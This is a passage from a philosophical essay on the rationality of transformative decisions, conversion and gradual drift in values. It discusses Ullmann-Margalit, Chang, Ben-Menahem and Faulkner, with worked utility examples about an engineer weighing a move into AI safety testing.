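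### Do the two selves share a scale?

The calculation also assumes that a 9 from the later self means the same as a 9 from the present one. But the size of a unit of utility is a matter of convention, like the size of a degree of temperature, and a person who changes her values may in effect change the scale. If the later self's points were worth only half as much as the present self's, her 9 would be 4.5 in present terms. Moving would then be worth between 4 and 4.5, and staying would score higher whatever the weight.

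One way to put different people on a common scale is to give each person's best option a 1 and the worst a 0. Pettigrew considers this for selves as the Zero-One Rule. With only two options, it gives a strange result for the engineer. Old Person gives staying 1 and moving 0, and New Person does the reverse. Moving is therefore worth 1 − *w*, where *w* is the weight of her present self. Staying is worth 1, because if she stays, both her selves have what they like best. So moving could at best tie, and only if her present self had no weight. Under this rule, anyone who currently prefers her old life should keep it, however much better the new one might become for her. Adding more options, such as unemployment or a job that both selves would love, would change the result, but then it would depend on which options one included.

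A better approach may be to look for things whose value to the person doesn't change. The engineer will probably dislike a month of back pain, and enjoy a week with her sister, about as much after the move as before it. If she would give up three such weeks to keep her present job and her later self would give up six to keep the new one, she can compare the strength of the two preferences. This works only if the weeks matter equally to both selves, and a person's feelings about her family can change with her work. Most career changes probably leave the value of some things unchanged, but the more completely a decision transforms someone, the fewer of these there will be, and the less confidence she can have in the comparison.

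### Present preferences and master functions

Chang doubts that the argument creates a problem for the ordinary theory. She suggests that the engineer could choose by her present preferences, provided they are fully informed, including about the preferences she may later have. Chang's example is a woman who prefers to remain child-free because of her career. After reading Ullmann-Margalit, the woman talks to friends who didn't want children and had them anyway, and looks up how parents' attitudes to work change. She might now prefer to take the risk, because she may be ecstatic once she has a child. She might still prefer childlessness, but less strongly. Or she might think that she would be miserable and deluded about it, which could strengthen her original preference. Her attitude to risk, which is also a present attitude, matters too.

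The engineer may therefore have given moving a 4 too soon. If she learns that most people who moved are glad, and she cares about being glad, the number may rise above 6, in which case she should go. If she thinks they are glad only because they have stopped noticing what they gave up, the number may fall. Either way, she has a reason for her choice. The suggestion also deals with the Disney World pass, since the man can take into account now that he won't enjoy it at 80.

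This answers the question the engineer faces during her two weeks, when she has to act and can only act on the preferences she has. Whether it answers Ullmann-Margalit depends on whether having to act gives Old Person any special authority. Chang says that the present self needn't be the "real" one, and that choosing by present preferences might be a default principle of rationality. But that default still favours Old Person. New Person can agree that the engineer chose in the only way she could and still think she chose badly. Ullmann-Margalit also had this kind of later judgment in mind when she asked who was posing the question about the boring parent.

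In some cases it seems fair for one self to overrule the other. Elster's Ulysses has his men tie him to the mast because he knows the Sirens' song will drive him mad, and nobody thinks his mad preferences should count. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who expects to inherit land and to become conservative. He signs away his future wealth to the peasants in a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so. Christine Korsgaard objected that the wife must then wrong either her young husband or her older one. On Chang's reading, Parfit seems to treat the young man as the real one, as the sane Ulysses is the real Ulysses. But the older man is not mad, and, as Chang says, a childless person and the parent he becomes are equally himself. The engineer resembles the parent. If she declined the job simply to stop her future self from existing, she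 would be treating that self as Ulysses treated his, even though hers would not be mad.

Chang's other suggestion is a "master" utility function, which the engineer's ideal self would have if she knew every fact, present and future, relevant to any choice in her life. This function could rank the two sets of preferences, presumably by how well her life would go under each. If it ranked New Person's preferences higher, the rational choice would be to move, even though she now prefers to stay.

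If there is such a function, the fourth step of Ullmann-Margalit's argument is false, because there is a third base from which to judge. But it is hard to say how the ideal self would arrive at her ranking. Old Person would keep her own values even if she had all the facts, so she might learn exactly how happy she would be in the new life and still think it the wrong kind of happiness. The same holds for New Person. The facts can't settle the ranking without some account of a good life that doesn't depend on either set of preferences.

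Many philosophers believe that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Chang relies on something like this when she says that sight gave May real goods, such as new skills and greater closeness to his wife and children, whatever seeing felt like. The view is consistent, but it also rejects the argument's first step, that a choice is rational only relative to the chooser's own desires. Pettigrew rejects a related position, the One True Utility Solution, partly because he finds the objectivism behind it implausibly strong. Even if one accepts the view, it may not help the engineer much. It is easy to say that sight or friendship is good for a person, but much harder to say that testing AI models on half the salary is better for her than a promotion at a company where she is happy, and it may be neither better nor worse.

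Chang objects more directly to the first step. If what is rational for a person depends only on their utility function at the time, it would be rational for them to wreck all their other projects whenever that function favoured it. The objection seems right, but it also counts against choosing by present preferences, even informed ones, unless something limits what those preferences may be. Chang offers choosing by present preferences as a reply that defenders of the standard theory could give, and her own account of how such choices can be rational is quite different.

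### Reasons that a commitment creates

Chang asks how the options compare at the moment of choice. If one is better, the person should take it, whether or not it will transform her. If they are exactly equal, she may as well toss a coin. Chang thinks many transformative choices are of neither kind, and tests this by slightly improving one option. Suppose that, for a certain woman, neither having a child nor remaining childless seems better. If the two were exactly equal, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option. Often it doesn't, which means they weren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". They are comparable and similar in overall value, but their merits are so different that a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice.

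The engineer can run the same test. If her two jobs were equally good, an extra thousand pounds a year from the testing organisation would make that job the better one. If she would still be torn, the jobs may be on a par.

Most theories of rational choice offer no further guidance at this point, because they assume that a choice cannot create a reason to make it. Chang rejects that assumption. She distinguishes "given" reasons, which hold whatever the person decides, from "will-based" reasons, which exist because the person has committed herself to something. A child's wish for a toy is a given reason for her mother to buy it if having it would make the child feel safe and happy. The wish can also be a will-based reason, because the mother has committed herself to the child's needs and interests. Chang argues that when given reasons are on a par, a person can create a will-based reason for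 one option by committing herself to some feature of it. She may then have most reason, all things considered, to choose that option.

So the engineer might commit herself to being one of the people who check that these systems are safe. The reasons on each side were on a par before, but the commitment gives her a reason to move that a colleague with the same talents and opportunities lacks. Chang thinks that making a choice can transform a person in this way, because she holds that our will-based reasons make us the sort of people we are. The commitment need not be a conscious effort of will. Chang mentions a man who thinks of himself as a swinging bachelor but would die to protect the person he has lived with for decades.

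One objection is that people could then give themselves reasons for anything, which philosophers call bootstrapping. G. A. Cohen raised it against Korsgaard, who traces reasons to the will. On her view, he argued, a Mafioso could acquire a reason to shoot his enemy's kneecaps off just by resolving to do it. Chang answers that as long as given reasons favour one option, they determine what a person should do, and commitments can decide only where given reasons have run out. There are strong given reasons against shooting people in the knees, so the Mafioso's resolve makes no difference to what he should do. Likewise, if having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice. And if the engineer couldn't pay for her sick father's care on the lower salary, committing herself to AI safety wouldn't justify the move.

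This deals with the Mafioso, but it also limits how the account applies to the engineer. If her 6 and 4 measure her given reasons, staying is better and she isn't entitled to override this by committing to leave. The account applies only if those numbers measure only her preferences, and the real merits of the two lives are on a par. Chang can say this because she treats reasons as facts about what is worth doing, which a person can get wrong. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from a person's desires will reply that the jobs might be on a par for Old Person but not for New Person, in which case the conflict between the two returns.

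The engineer also has a practical problem, because options that are on a par can feel just like options she doesn't know enough about. Chang says it would be a mistake to go on looking for a deciding reason when the options really are on a par, because there isn't one. But the engineer can only notice that she has stopped finding new reasons, which doesn't show that there are none left, and two weeks is not a long time to look. If she commits too early, she may stop looking when one more conversation would have settled the question.

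A critic can still ask why she committed herself to the testing organisation rather than to the payments company, since by hypothesis nothing favoured one commitment over the other. The arbitrariness that Ullmann-Margalit's critics find in opting seems to have moved from the choice to the commitment that comes before it. Chang would say that this confuses committing with what she calls plumping, which is selecting an option for no reason. Committing to a job gives someone a new reason to stay in it, which plumping for it does not. Chang also distinguishes committing from letting circumstances decide, as when a couple have children because all their friends are doing so.

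The difference matters more after the decision than before it. The engineer's commitment explains why she should keep going through a dull first year, and why it isn't foolish to turn down an equally good offer. If Chang is right, New Person can also trace some of her reasons to a commitment Old Person made on purpose, whereas on Ullmann-Margalit's picture she simply finds herself with new standards. But the commitment doesn't show that committing to the payments company instead would have been a mistake.

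### Arbitrary, permitted or justified

On Chang's reading, Ullmann-Margalit thought that all a person can do in these cases is make "a leap of faith" and opt arbitrarily. The argument from discontinuity doesn't show that the choice is arbitrary in the sense that no reasoning could rule anything out. Suppose the engineer also has an offer from an advertising firm, which she rates 3 now and expects she would rate 5 after some years there. Staying is better however much New Person's opinion counts, because the new job would satisfy her less by her present standards and she would never become satisfied enough to make up for it. Old Person therefore has a good reason to decline. She can also be faulted for how she decides, for example if she doesn't talk to anyone who has made the move.

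She is permitted either to stay or to move to the testing organisation. Her present values favour staying. Moving is better if she gives those values a weight below 0.6, and no argument so far has shown that the weight must be above or below that figure. This is less than Ullmann-Margalit's ideal opter hoped for, since he wanted the best option and not one of two acceptable ones. It is enough to justify her word "reasonable", and it means that a colleague with the same values could reasonably turn down the same job on the same terms.

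Commitment can add to this only if her given reasons have really run out and she has put herself behind the choice instead of just signing the contract. She then has more reason to do the work than he has, which justifies her in going and in staying. When his start-up sells for a large sum, she can give him a reason for being where she is, but she has no grounds for telling him that he should have come too.

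## Is conversion ever a response to reasons?

The engineer who resigned after the meeting about the checkout button never weighed one life against another. By the time she acted, only one life looked possible to her, so she had no choice to settle by weighing reasons or making a commitment. If she was reasonable, it must be because of how her view changed in the month before she resigned.

### Willed conversion and self-surrender

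The American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), defined conversion as a process, "gradual or sudden", in which a divided and unhappy self that feels it is in the wrong becomes unified, happy and sure of being right, through a firmer hold on religious realities. This definition describes how conversion feels but leaves open whether the convert had any grounds for her new beliefs.

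William James thought religious conversion was only one form of a broader kind of change. In his lecture *The Divided Self, and the Process of Its Unification*, he retells the essayist John Foster's story of a young man who wasted his inheritance on companions who then dropped him. The man went out meaning to kill himself, but stopped on a hill overlooking the estates he had lost. After sitting there for hours, he jumped up, determined to own all of them again. He began by shovelling coal for a few pence, spent almost nothing, and died a miser worth £60,000. He planned very well after that day, but he seems to have learned nothing new on the hill, since he already knew he was poor. His poverty was a good reason to want money, but it didn't justify hoarding it once he was rich.

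The French philosopher Jouffroy, whom James quotes in the same lecture, lost his faith in a way that looks much more like reasoning. After long being troubled by doubts, he walked up and down his room one December night, following his thoughts from layer to layer until none of his beliefs were left. He had tried to hold on to them, and the days that followed were the saddest of his life, so wishful thinking can hardly explain the change. His case also fits poorly with Ullmann-Margalit's view that converts judge their old life wrong or wicked, because he missed his old faith even though he thought it was mistaken.

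James borrowed from his student Edwin Starbuck a distinction between volitional conversion, which the convert consciously chooses, and conversion by self-surrender, in which she stops striving and the change seems to come to her. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* he calls the volitional kind less interesting because self-surrender shows more of the subconscious processes involved. He thought these processes could mature for years before a person suddenly noticed the result.

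Augustine's conversion has something of both. He tried for a long time to will the change and couldn't, answering each summons with "presently". Then he heard a voice in a garden telling him to take and read, opened the Bible at random, and the struggle was over. But by his own account he was already convinced that he should live as a Christian, and his old habits still pleased him and held him back. If so, he had his reasons before he heard the voice, and the voice only got him to act on them.

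In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, someone who consciously chooses to convert while her old life still looks possible is opting, even if she calls it converting. What Ullmann-Margalit means by converting is closer to self-surrender, the kind of conversion in which it is hardest to see what reasons could contribute.

### Into communism and out of it

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* cites the memoirs of two political converts, the American journalist Whittaker Chambers and the Hungarian-born novelist Arthur Koestler, who both became communists and later turned against communism. The political theorist Corey Robin, quoted in Holbo's *Belief In Hell As The Basis For Faith* (2019), called the political convert "the poster child of the Cold War".

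Chambers described communism as a "simple, rational faith". According to Mind Matters (2021), a news site that published excerpts from his memoir, communism appealed to him as the most logical way to understand human life in a world without God. So he had a kind of reason for converting, but it depended on the very large premise that there is no God. Rejecting communism later drove him to consider suicide several times.

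Koestler wrote that after he finished Friedrich Engels's *Ludwig Feuerbach* and Lenin's *State and Revolution*, something "clicked" in his brain and the whole universe fell into place like a jigsaw. The writer Bernard Avishai, who quotes the passage, observes that Koestler had never identified with ordinary workers and that the political impulses he had picked up as a Zionist pulled the other way. Avishai connects the conversion with Koestler's emotional fragility and his dream of a scientific community that would master history. Koestler himself later called the attraction "neurotic".

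*The God That Failed*, a collection of essays by former communists and sympathisers, including Koestler, makes the more general claim that a faith "grows like a tree" and that persuasion only completes a process that has been maturing where no persuasion can reach (quoted in Goodreads' *The God that Failed Quotes*). This is close to James's view of self-surrender. But the contributors had all turned away from communism, and they may have preferred to remember their old belief as something that grew in them without their help.

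According to the Marxist historian Isaac Deutscher, a hostile critic of the ex-communists, they had found the miseries of capitalism unbearable before they became communists, and the Russian revolution made those miseries starker and an end to them seem near. Few of them foresaw the bloodshed. On this description, they had noticed something real, even if they were badly wrong about the remedy.

### Cause, reasons and justification

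Suppose Avishai is right that emotional need drew Koestler to the party. It doesn't follow that he had no reasons to join, because there are three questions here that are easy to run together:

1. What caused the person to convert?
2. Did she have reasons for the new view at the time, by standards she already accepted?
3. Can she justify the view now?

A conversion is a response to reasons only if reasons available at the time helped cause it. A bad cause doesn't rule out good reasons, since a man may open a book because he is lonely and find a sound argument in it. A good justification now doesn't show that he had one when he converted, because he may have found it years later.

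| Convert | Cause | Reasons available at the time | Justification afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young man on the hill | The sight of his lost estates, after hours of brooding | Good ones for earning a living, none for lifelong hoarding | None, unless wealth is worth having for its own sake |
| Jouffroy | Long doubt and a night of thinking | Yes, if his doubts were sound | The same reasoning |
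| Augustine | A voice and a verse, after a long struggle | Yes, by his own account | The reasons that had convinced him, and his new faith |
| Koestler, on joining | His reading and, for Avishai, emotional need | Some, if he saw the misery that Deutscher describes | He later thought there was none |

These answers are rough, because they depend on what the converts and their critics chose to report.

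### The framework argument

Ullmann-Margalit had a second argument besides the one from discontinuity. It concerns whether reasons are available at the time, and if it works, they never are when the change goes deep enough. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Something counts as a reason only by the standards of some framework, such as a morality or a logic.
2. A reason for adopting a framework must come either from inside that framework or from another one.
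3. If it comes from inside, it can persuade only people who have already adopted the framework. If it comes from another, someone can ask for a reason to adopt that one.
4. So at some point people adopt a framework without a reason.

Her own comparisons are with deduction, which nobody can justify without using it, and with morality, because moral reasons can't persuade someone who is asking whether to accept moral reasons at all. She concluded, in a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, that people settle their most basic canons "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". So if choosing means taking an option for a reason, people don't choose these canons.

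She meant this to apply to our most fundamental choices, including an opter's choice of a new way of life, but it applies most strongly to converts. The engineer who opted expected her values to change, but her ways of telling a good argument from a bad one could stay the same. She also saw merit on both sides while she was deciding, so she could compare them, at least roughly. A convert may lose the standards she would need for the comparison, and afterwards she sees no merit in the old side. She also can't give practical reasons for her choice, because as she sees it she didn't choose.

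Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, defines full conversion by these difficulties. The person could not beforehand have seen or reasoned her way to what she now believes, she cannot afterwards make sense of her old outlook by any standard she still holds, and she did not choose the change. His model is Saint Paul, who set out for Damascus to arrest the followers of Jesus and instead began preaching their faith. James, in his lecture *Conversion*, also treats Paul as the most eminent of the instantaneous converts. Faulkner calls lesser changes "revolutions". Adopting a new scientific theory is a revolution because scientists can use the new theory to explain why the old one worked. Becoming a parent is also a revolution, because people can choose it.

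By this definition, nobody who fully converts had reasons beforehand for her new judgments. The important question is how many real converts meet the definition. The engineer who resigned probably doesn't, because she understood the argument about AI before she accepted it, and she spent a month looking for a mistake in it with the same habits of mind she used on payment software.

### Fisch's outside trigger

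Menachem Fisch met the same problem in the philosophy of science. On Ben-Menahem's account, he agrees with Karl Popper and others that scientists should test and criticise their theories, and with Thomas Kuhn and others that they can do so only from inside a shared framework, which Kuhn called a paradigm. Scientists then seem to have no rational way of criticising the paradigm itself. Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to a religious conversion, which suggests that it has causes but no reasons. Fisch is unwilling to accept this, and Ben-Menahem presumes this is partly because people do compare the old framework with the new one and give reasons for their verdict.

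So only the first step out of the old framework needs a different explanation. Fisch attributes it to an outside trigger, which need not be an argument, and the ambivalence that follows. Ben-Menahem grants that Darwin's encounter with Malthus's work fits this account. Koestler's break with communism may fit it too. The book chapter *Moving away from Communism* describes him as a disillusioned communist who stood before the executioner and survived, and someone who has faced his own execution might well reconsider how many deaths a cause can justify.

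Fisch's account also has a problem with the trigger. If the trigger unsettles a person because it matters by standards she already has, then those standards gave her a reason, and Fisch didn't need to look outside them. If it matters by none of her standards, it resembles a blow to the head, Faulkner's comparison for sudden revelation, and it's unclear why anyone should respect the doubt that follows. Fisch could answer that the person is rational because of how she examines the doubt, wherever it came from. That seems right, but then her rationality depends on the period of ambivalence, and it makes no difference that the trigger came from outside.

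### Ben-Menahem's reply

Ben-Menahem cites the history of geometry, as well as Einstein's puzzle about gravity, to argue that conversion doesn't need an outside trigger. Euclid's fifth postulate, about parallel lines, seemed doubtful even to Euclid, and for generations mathematicians wondered whether it was a separate axiom or could be proved from the others. Their attempts to settle the question led several of them, at around the same time, to geometries that did without the postulate.

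One might object that these are changes of theory, not conversions. *Forms of Life and Ontological Conversion* distinguishes conversion from the evolution of a way of life, and requires a crisis that makes the person reject the old one. But a crisis can come from a person's own thoughts, as Jouffroy's did when he was alone in a bedroom.

Ben-Menahem mainly argues against comparing a person's beliefs to a deductive system. In such a system, everything follows from a few axioms that can't be proved within it. If a person's beliefs worked this way, their deepest norms would be beyond criticism. Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions with little or no reasoning, but she denies that logic prevents them from doing better.

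She argues, first, that nobody's beliefs form such a system. People can't make all their beliefs explicit, or even say where one belief stops and another starts, and they are often wrong about which of their commitments are fundamental. Scientists also work without axioms that are protected from revision. They test a theory by its consequences and amend or replace it when it keeps failing, and even Kuhn admitted that unsolved problems eventually lead scientists to abandon a paradigm. She thinks people can revise their norms in the same way when they find the results disagreeable. Finding a result disagreeable is itself a normative judgment, but a person can make it with norms she already has. And even someone whose beliefs did form a deductive system could come to doubt the axioms on seeing what followed from them.

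Her small example is a person who enjoys eating meat, learns how much environmental damage cattle do, and becomes a vegetarian. If his religion demands animal sacrifice, he might give up the religion as well, and neither step would be irrational. Her larger examples are people who lose faith in communism, patriotism or life on a kibbutz. She says they generally question the foundations of the ideology only once they realise where it has led.

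Two lessons of *The God That Failed* are that the end justifies the means only within narrow limits and that nobody can treat human beings as units in political arithmetic. Miles (1974) quotes Koestler's remark that he went to communism as one goes to fresh water and left it as one climbs out of a poisoned river. If the image is accurate, he wanted much the same thing throughout and discovered that the party didn't supply it, so he had reasons to leave by the standards he held when he joined.

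A committed believer can accept almost any consequence of his creed, however. He may see the same executions as necessary for a classless society, in which case his creed determines what he finds disagreeable. Ben-Menahem's reply works only if he has some values that he didn't get from the creed, such as a dislike of cruelty or loyalty to a friend whom the party has arrested. Nearly everyone has such values, which is a good reason to doubt that many people judge everything by a single framework, as the framework argument seems to assume they do.

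Her reply also explains leaving a creed better than joining one. Seeing where a creed leads can give a person reason to abandon it without giving her reason to adopt any particular replacement. The misery that Deutscher's converts saw counted against capitalism, but it was not enough to justify following Lenin.

Ben-Menahem finds a further clue in Hili Razinsky's book on ambivalence. Fisch thinks ambivalence begins after the trigger, but Razinsky thinks it is there all along. People ordinarily doubt some of their beliefs and then doubt those doubts, and Razinsky regards this as part of being rational. Ben-Menahem gives the example of a scientist who believes her hypothesis, honestly tries to refute it, and would be much happier if it survived. If Razinsky is right, a deep change can start from an attitude the person already had, without any break in the self.

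This explanation fits Augustine well, since he said that he was present in both of his wills. It also fits the new communist to a small degree. Koestler recalled that only the occasional fear of losing faith again could disturb the convert's serenity, and someone with that fear already has some idea of what might shake his faith. Ben-Menahem calls the explanation partial, and it fits some cases better than others. It shows where the materials for a change come from. But a person who feels drawn both ways could go either way, so it doesn't show that she had better reasons for the side she ended up on.

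### When the standards of evidence change

Most of Ben-Menahem's disillusioned believers could keep their idea of what counts as evidence. Faulkner discusses a harder case, adapted from the philosopher Michael Lynch. In it, Cain relies on fossils and historical records and thinks the Earth is far older than 7,000 years. Abel agreed until he had a sudden religious experience. He now regards the Bible as the most reliable guide to such matters, so he thinks the Earth is 7,000 years old.

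Lynch calls this kind of disagreement "deep". Abel and Cain both want the truth about the Earth's age, but their methods give incompatible answers. They share no further principle that would decide between the methods, and each can defend his own only with a circular argument. Showing Abel the consequences of his belief doesn't help much, because he no longer counts fossils as evidence about the Earth's age.

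Ben-Menahem could reply that real people usually share some further principle. Abel presumably still trusts a parish register about his grandmother's age and a geologist about where to drill a well. By his own present standards, he therefore has to explain why records and rocks are unreliable only about the distant past, and he can reason about that difficulty. But this reasoning counts against his new view. It lets him criticise his conversion without showing that reasons led him to it. By the standards he shared with Cain until that day, he had no reason to convert.

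Other changes in what counts as evidence are easier to justify. Suppose the engineer used to accept only logged failures as evidence that a system was dangerous. By that standard, an argument about AI systems that nobody has built yet is speculation. Then she remembers an outage that no log had predicted, but that a colleague had foreseen by working through the design on a whiteboard. Her old standard has a poor record even when judged by logged failures, so she has grounds to loosen it, much as scientists amend a theory that keeps failing. If she loosened it only because people she admired argued in the new way, that would explain the change but give her a much weaker reason for it.

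Conversion may also fall somewhere in between. In discussing scientific revolutions, Faulkner suggests that a route from the old outlook to the new may exist even if the person can't see it at the time. The change would then make the person aware of reasons that were already there, rather as a diagram does in mathematics. Koestler's click might have been like this, or he might have found a pattern because he badly wanted one. Everything would probably seem to fall into place in either case, so that feeling is poor evidence that the convert has understood something.

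### What a convert can say afterwards

Converts can usually explain why they used to think differently. Paul, for example, could say that he had been blind and came to see. Faulkner points out that such stories attribute a massive error to the old self and then tell how it ended, which isn't enough to justify the new view to anyone who hasn't converted. To do that, the convert needs some norm or value that both outlooks share. A fair test is to ask a convert what was right about her old view and which of her old standards supports the new one.

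The engineer's beliefs about AI pass this test, because she can repeat the argument to her old team and they can check it. Her loss of interest in the meeting about the checkout button is harder to justify to them. A colleague could accept the whole argument and still enjoy designing buttons, so something besides the argument must have made her work less interesting to her.

Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could get there by deliberating from motives she already has. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army although he hates everything about military life. If the engineer already cared about harm to strangers, she could have deliberated her way to the new work, so she had a reason for it in Williams's sense even if she didn't get there by deliberating. John McDowell pointed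 out that a conversion might instead give someone motives she couldn't have reached by deliberating. If that happened to the engineer, she can now explain why the work matters to her, but her old motives gave her no reason to start caring about it.

### Reasons for letting it happen

Nobody can just decide to be convinced, but a person can have reasons for putting herself in situations where that might happen. Pascal advised people who couldn't believe in God to take holy water and have masses said, and to let belief follow. James objected that a faith adopted by calculation would lack "the inner soul of faith's reality". Faulkner answers that someone who has only taken up the practices doesn't yet have faith, but that the faith may be genuine once it comes. He compares this to going to sleep, where a person creates the right conditions and then sleep comes or doesn't.

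He thinks this can be reasonable when someone's old way of life is in crisis and she knows of another. Plenty Coups was the last great chief of the Crow, for whom courage had meant planting a stick in battle and not retreating from it. After they moved to a reservation, nobody could be brave in that way. Plenty Coups dreamed about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and came to think of courage as listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their lands. The philosopher Jonathan Lear, whose account Faulkner follows, says that Plenty Coups acted out of "radical hope", meaning hope for a revival in a form he couldn't yet understand.

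This hope gave Plenty Coups a reason to look for a new idea of courage, but not a reason to accept any particular one. Similarly, an engineer who has lost interest in her work might join a reading group on AI partly to find out whether she could come to care about something else. That is a good reason to go, but she will still need reasons for whatever she comes to believe there. She may become convinced without them. Faulkner cites psychological research in which social pressure changed people's private judgments as well as their outward behaviour.

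## Is it rational to drift into a new life?

The engineer who drifted into AI safety work had a sensible reason for each step. Together, the steps changed her values, but none of her reasons was a reason for that change. Some people deliberately divide a big decision into steps like hers, and there are good arguments for doing so. Those arguments explain much of why drifting seems reasonable, but they depend on conditions that a drifter may not meet.

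### Small steps on purpose

Ullmann-Margalit gave two examples of this small-step strategy. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man lives with him first, which gives her a sense of life as his wife and of the person she would be. A scholar who could take up a chair in a country she has never visited arranges to teach there for a term, then perhaps to stay for a year with her family, before deciding. Ullmann-Margalit thought the strategy reasonable wherever it is available, because it removes the two heaviest burdens of opting, the sharp break in a person's life and the lack of a way back. It isn't available for some decisions, such as having a child.

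In *Second-Order Decisions*, she and Sunstein treat small steps as one of several strategies that people adopt in advance to avoid a hard decision or make it easier. Adopting such a strategy is what they call a second-order decision. The strategies differ in when someone has to do the thinking:

| Strategy | Thought beforehand | Thought at the time | What the engineer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
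| Small steps | Little | Little | Take the course and see |
| A rule | A lot | Little | Refuse any job below a certain salary |
| Delegation | Little | A lot, by someone else | Let her sister decide |
| No simplifying strategy | A lot | A lot | Deliberate for months, then start again on the last day |

Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein put Hamlet in the last row, along with characters from Henry James novels and dysfunctional governments.

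*Second-Order Decisions* compares strategies by adding the burden of deciding, which includes time, anxiety and expected regret, to the harm from mistakes. In his 2023 revision, Sunstein cautions that the two can't simply be added, because they have no common scale. Still, small steps should keep both low for someone who lacks information and has reason to fear surprises, since each step takes little thought and she can go back if it turns out badly.

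Some of their support for this comes from the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve the problems of a computer-simulated region. They could improve the care of cattle, immunise children or drill wells. Most of them eventually caused disasters because they didn't see how one measure would affect everything else, and the few who succeeded took small, reversible steps. But the goal of Dörner's game stayed the same throughout, whereas the steps someone takes into a new life can change what she wants.

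Taking small steps has drawbacks even when a person's goals stay fixed. Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein list difficulty in planning, repeated mistakes and the total effort of many small decisions, which can exceed that of one large one. In his revision, Sunstein adds that taking small steps amounts to a big, if temporary, decision in favour of the status quo. For example, someone who spends two years trying out alternatives to a job that makes her miserable stays in that job for two more years.

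### What a trial is worth

Suppose that moving to AI safety would be worth 10 to an engineer if the work suits her and −5 if it doesn't, and that staying where she is would be worth 0. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the work will suit her. If she leaps, the expected value is (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 5) = 1, so leaping is slightly better than staying.

Now suppose she can first take a three-month trial that shows her for certain whether the work suits her. She would lose 1 in pay and trouble. She will move only if the work suits her, so the expected value is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 0) − 1 = 3. The trial helps by sparing her the loss of 5 if the work doesn't suit her, not by making the work more likely to suit her. Avoiding that loss is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, so she should accept no more than 3 in lost pay and trouble for the trial.

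Real trials are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not the work suits her, the probability that she moves and the work suits her is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability that she moves and it doesn't is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

| What she does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaps | (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 5) | 1 |
| Takes a trial that is always right | (0.4 × 10) − 1 | 3 |
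| Takes a trial that is right 80% of the time | (0.32 × 10) − (0.12 × 5) − 1 | 1.6 |
| Takes a trial that is right 70% of the time | (0.28 × 10) − (0.18 × 5) − 1 | 0.9 |
| Leaps after cutting the possible loss to 3 | (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 3) | 2.2 |

Given what the engineer gives up for the trial, it is better than leaping only if its result is right more than about 71% of the time. The last row shows a different precaution, "hedge clipping", which means limiting the harm a move could do, for example by securing housing before emigrating. The Max Planck Society distinguishes this from "testing the waters", which means taking small, reversible steps before a full commitment. If the engineer's employer promised to take her back within a year, and she gave up nothing for the promise, she might do better to leap than to take an unreliable trial.

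A fellowship may not be a reliable trial of a job. McCoy and Ullman point out that people tend to explain behaviour by a person's character and underrate her surroundings. After three months among friendly people, with a clear project and no office politics, the engineer may mistake her enjoyment of the fellowship for a love of testing AI models.

These calculations assume that the 10 and the 5 already exist and that discovering them doesn't change them.

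### Steps that change the standard

Now suppose that each step makes the engineer value the new kind of life 2 points more than before. She looks only at the next step, and each time it seems worth 1 point to her. But the later steps look good to her only because the earlier ones changed her values. By her original preferences, each step is worse than the one before.

| Step | Value by her preferences when she takes it | Value by her starting preferences | Running total by her starting preferences |
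|---|---|---|---|
| Reading course | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Weekend project | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fellowship | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| The post | +1 | −5 | −8 |

If someone had offered her all four steps as a package at the start, she would have refused, because the package was worth −8 to her. Her best plan at that point was to take the course and stop. Yet she took all four steps without making a mistake in reasoning at any of them.

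She doesn't regret it, though. If each change in her values raised her opinion of all four steps equally, she now rates them at 9, 7, 5 and 3, for a total of 24. With Pettigrew's weights, the whole sequence is better than staying put as long as her starting self has a weight below 0.75. So the new life may well be acceptable, but unlike a careful opter, she never compared the two sets of values.

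Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein discuss a different problem, in which small steps can each be rational and still add up to "harm or even disaster", as with cigarettes, chocolate cake or gambling at weekends. Their remedy is a rule, such as smoking only after dinner. The smoker can see at any time that the total is bad for her, so the rule serves both her earlier and later selves. But if the engineer had made a rule at the start against taking more than one step, her later self would have thought it narrow-minded.

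Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein also say that a person who takes small steps is in effect delegating the decision to her future self. That can be sensible, since the future self may know more or be under less pressure. But people are usually careful to delegate to someone who shares their aims, and in his revision Sunstein mentions distrust of one's future self as a drawback. If the fellowship changes what the engineer wants, she will have handed the decision to someone with different aims.

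The scholar with the foreign chair might run into the same difficulty. Ullmann-Margalit remarks that after the term and the year abroad, the scholar probably won't see her final decision as a case of opting any more. The scholar may have learned that living there wouldn't change her much, in which case the strategy has worked. Or her time abroad may have already changed her, so that accepting the chair seems natural. In that case she has drifted, even though she began deliberately and knew that the decision was big.

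### Has she learned what she likes, or come to like it?

A trial can inform the engineer only about things she tries in it. Three months of testing AI models may teach her how the work feels and whether she is good at it, but will teach her nothing new about payment systems or time with her sister. If she still rates those as she did before, the fellowship has probably revealed a preference she already had. If payment systems now strike her as trivial, the fellowship has probably changed her preferences. This test isn't perfect, because a person can think less of a wine after tasting a better one without any change in her taste.

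It would help if she wrote down, before the first step, what would make the new work worth doing. When the fellowship ends, she can check the job against the list. If the job has what she wanted, the trial has worked. If she wants to discard the list, she may have changed, or she may have described her wishes badly in the first place. Her sister, who knew her before the course, might be a better judge of which it is.

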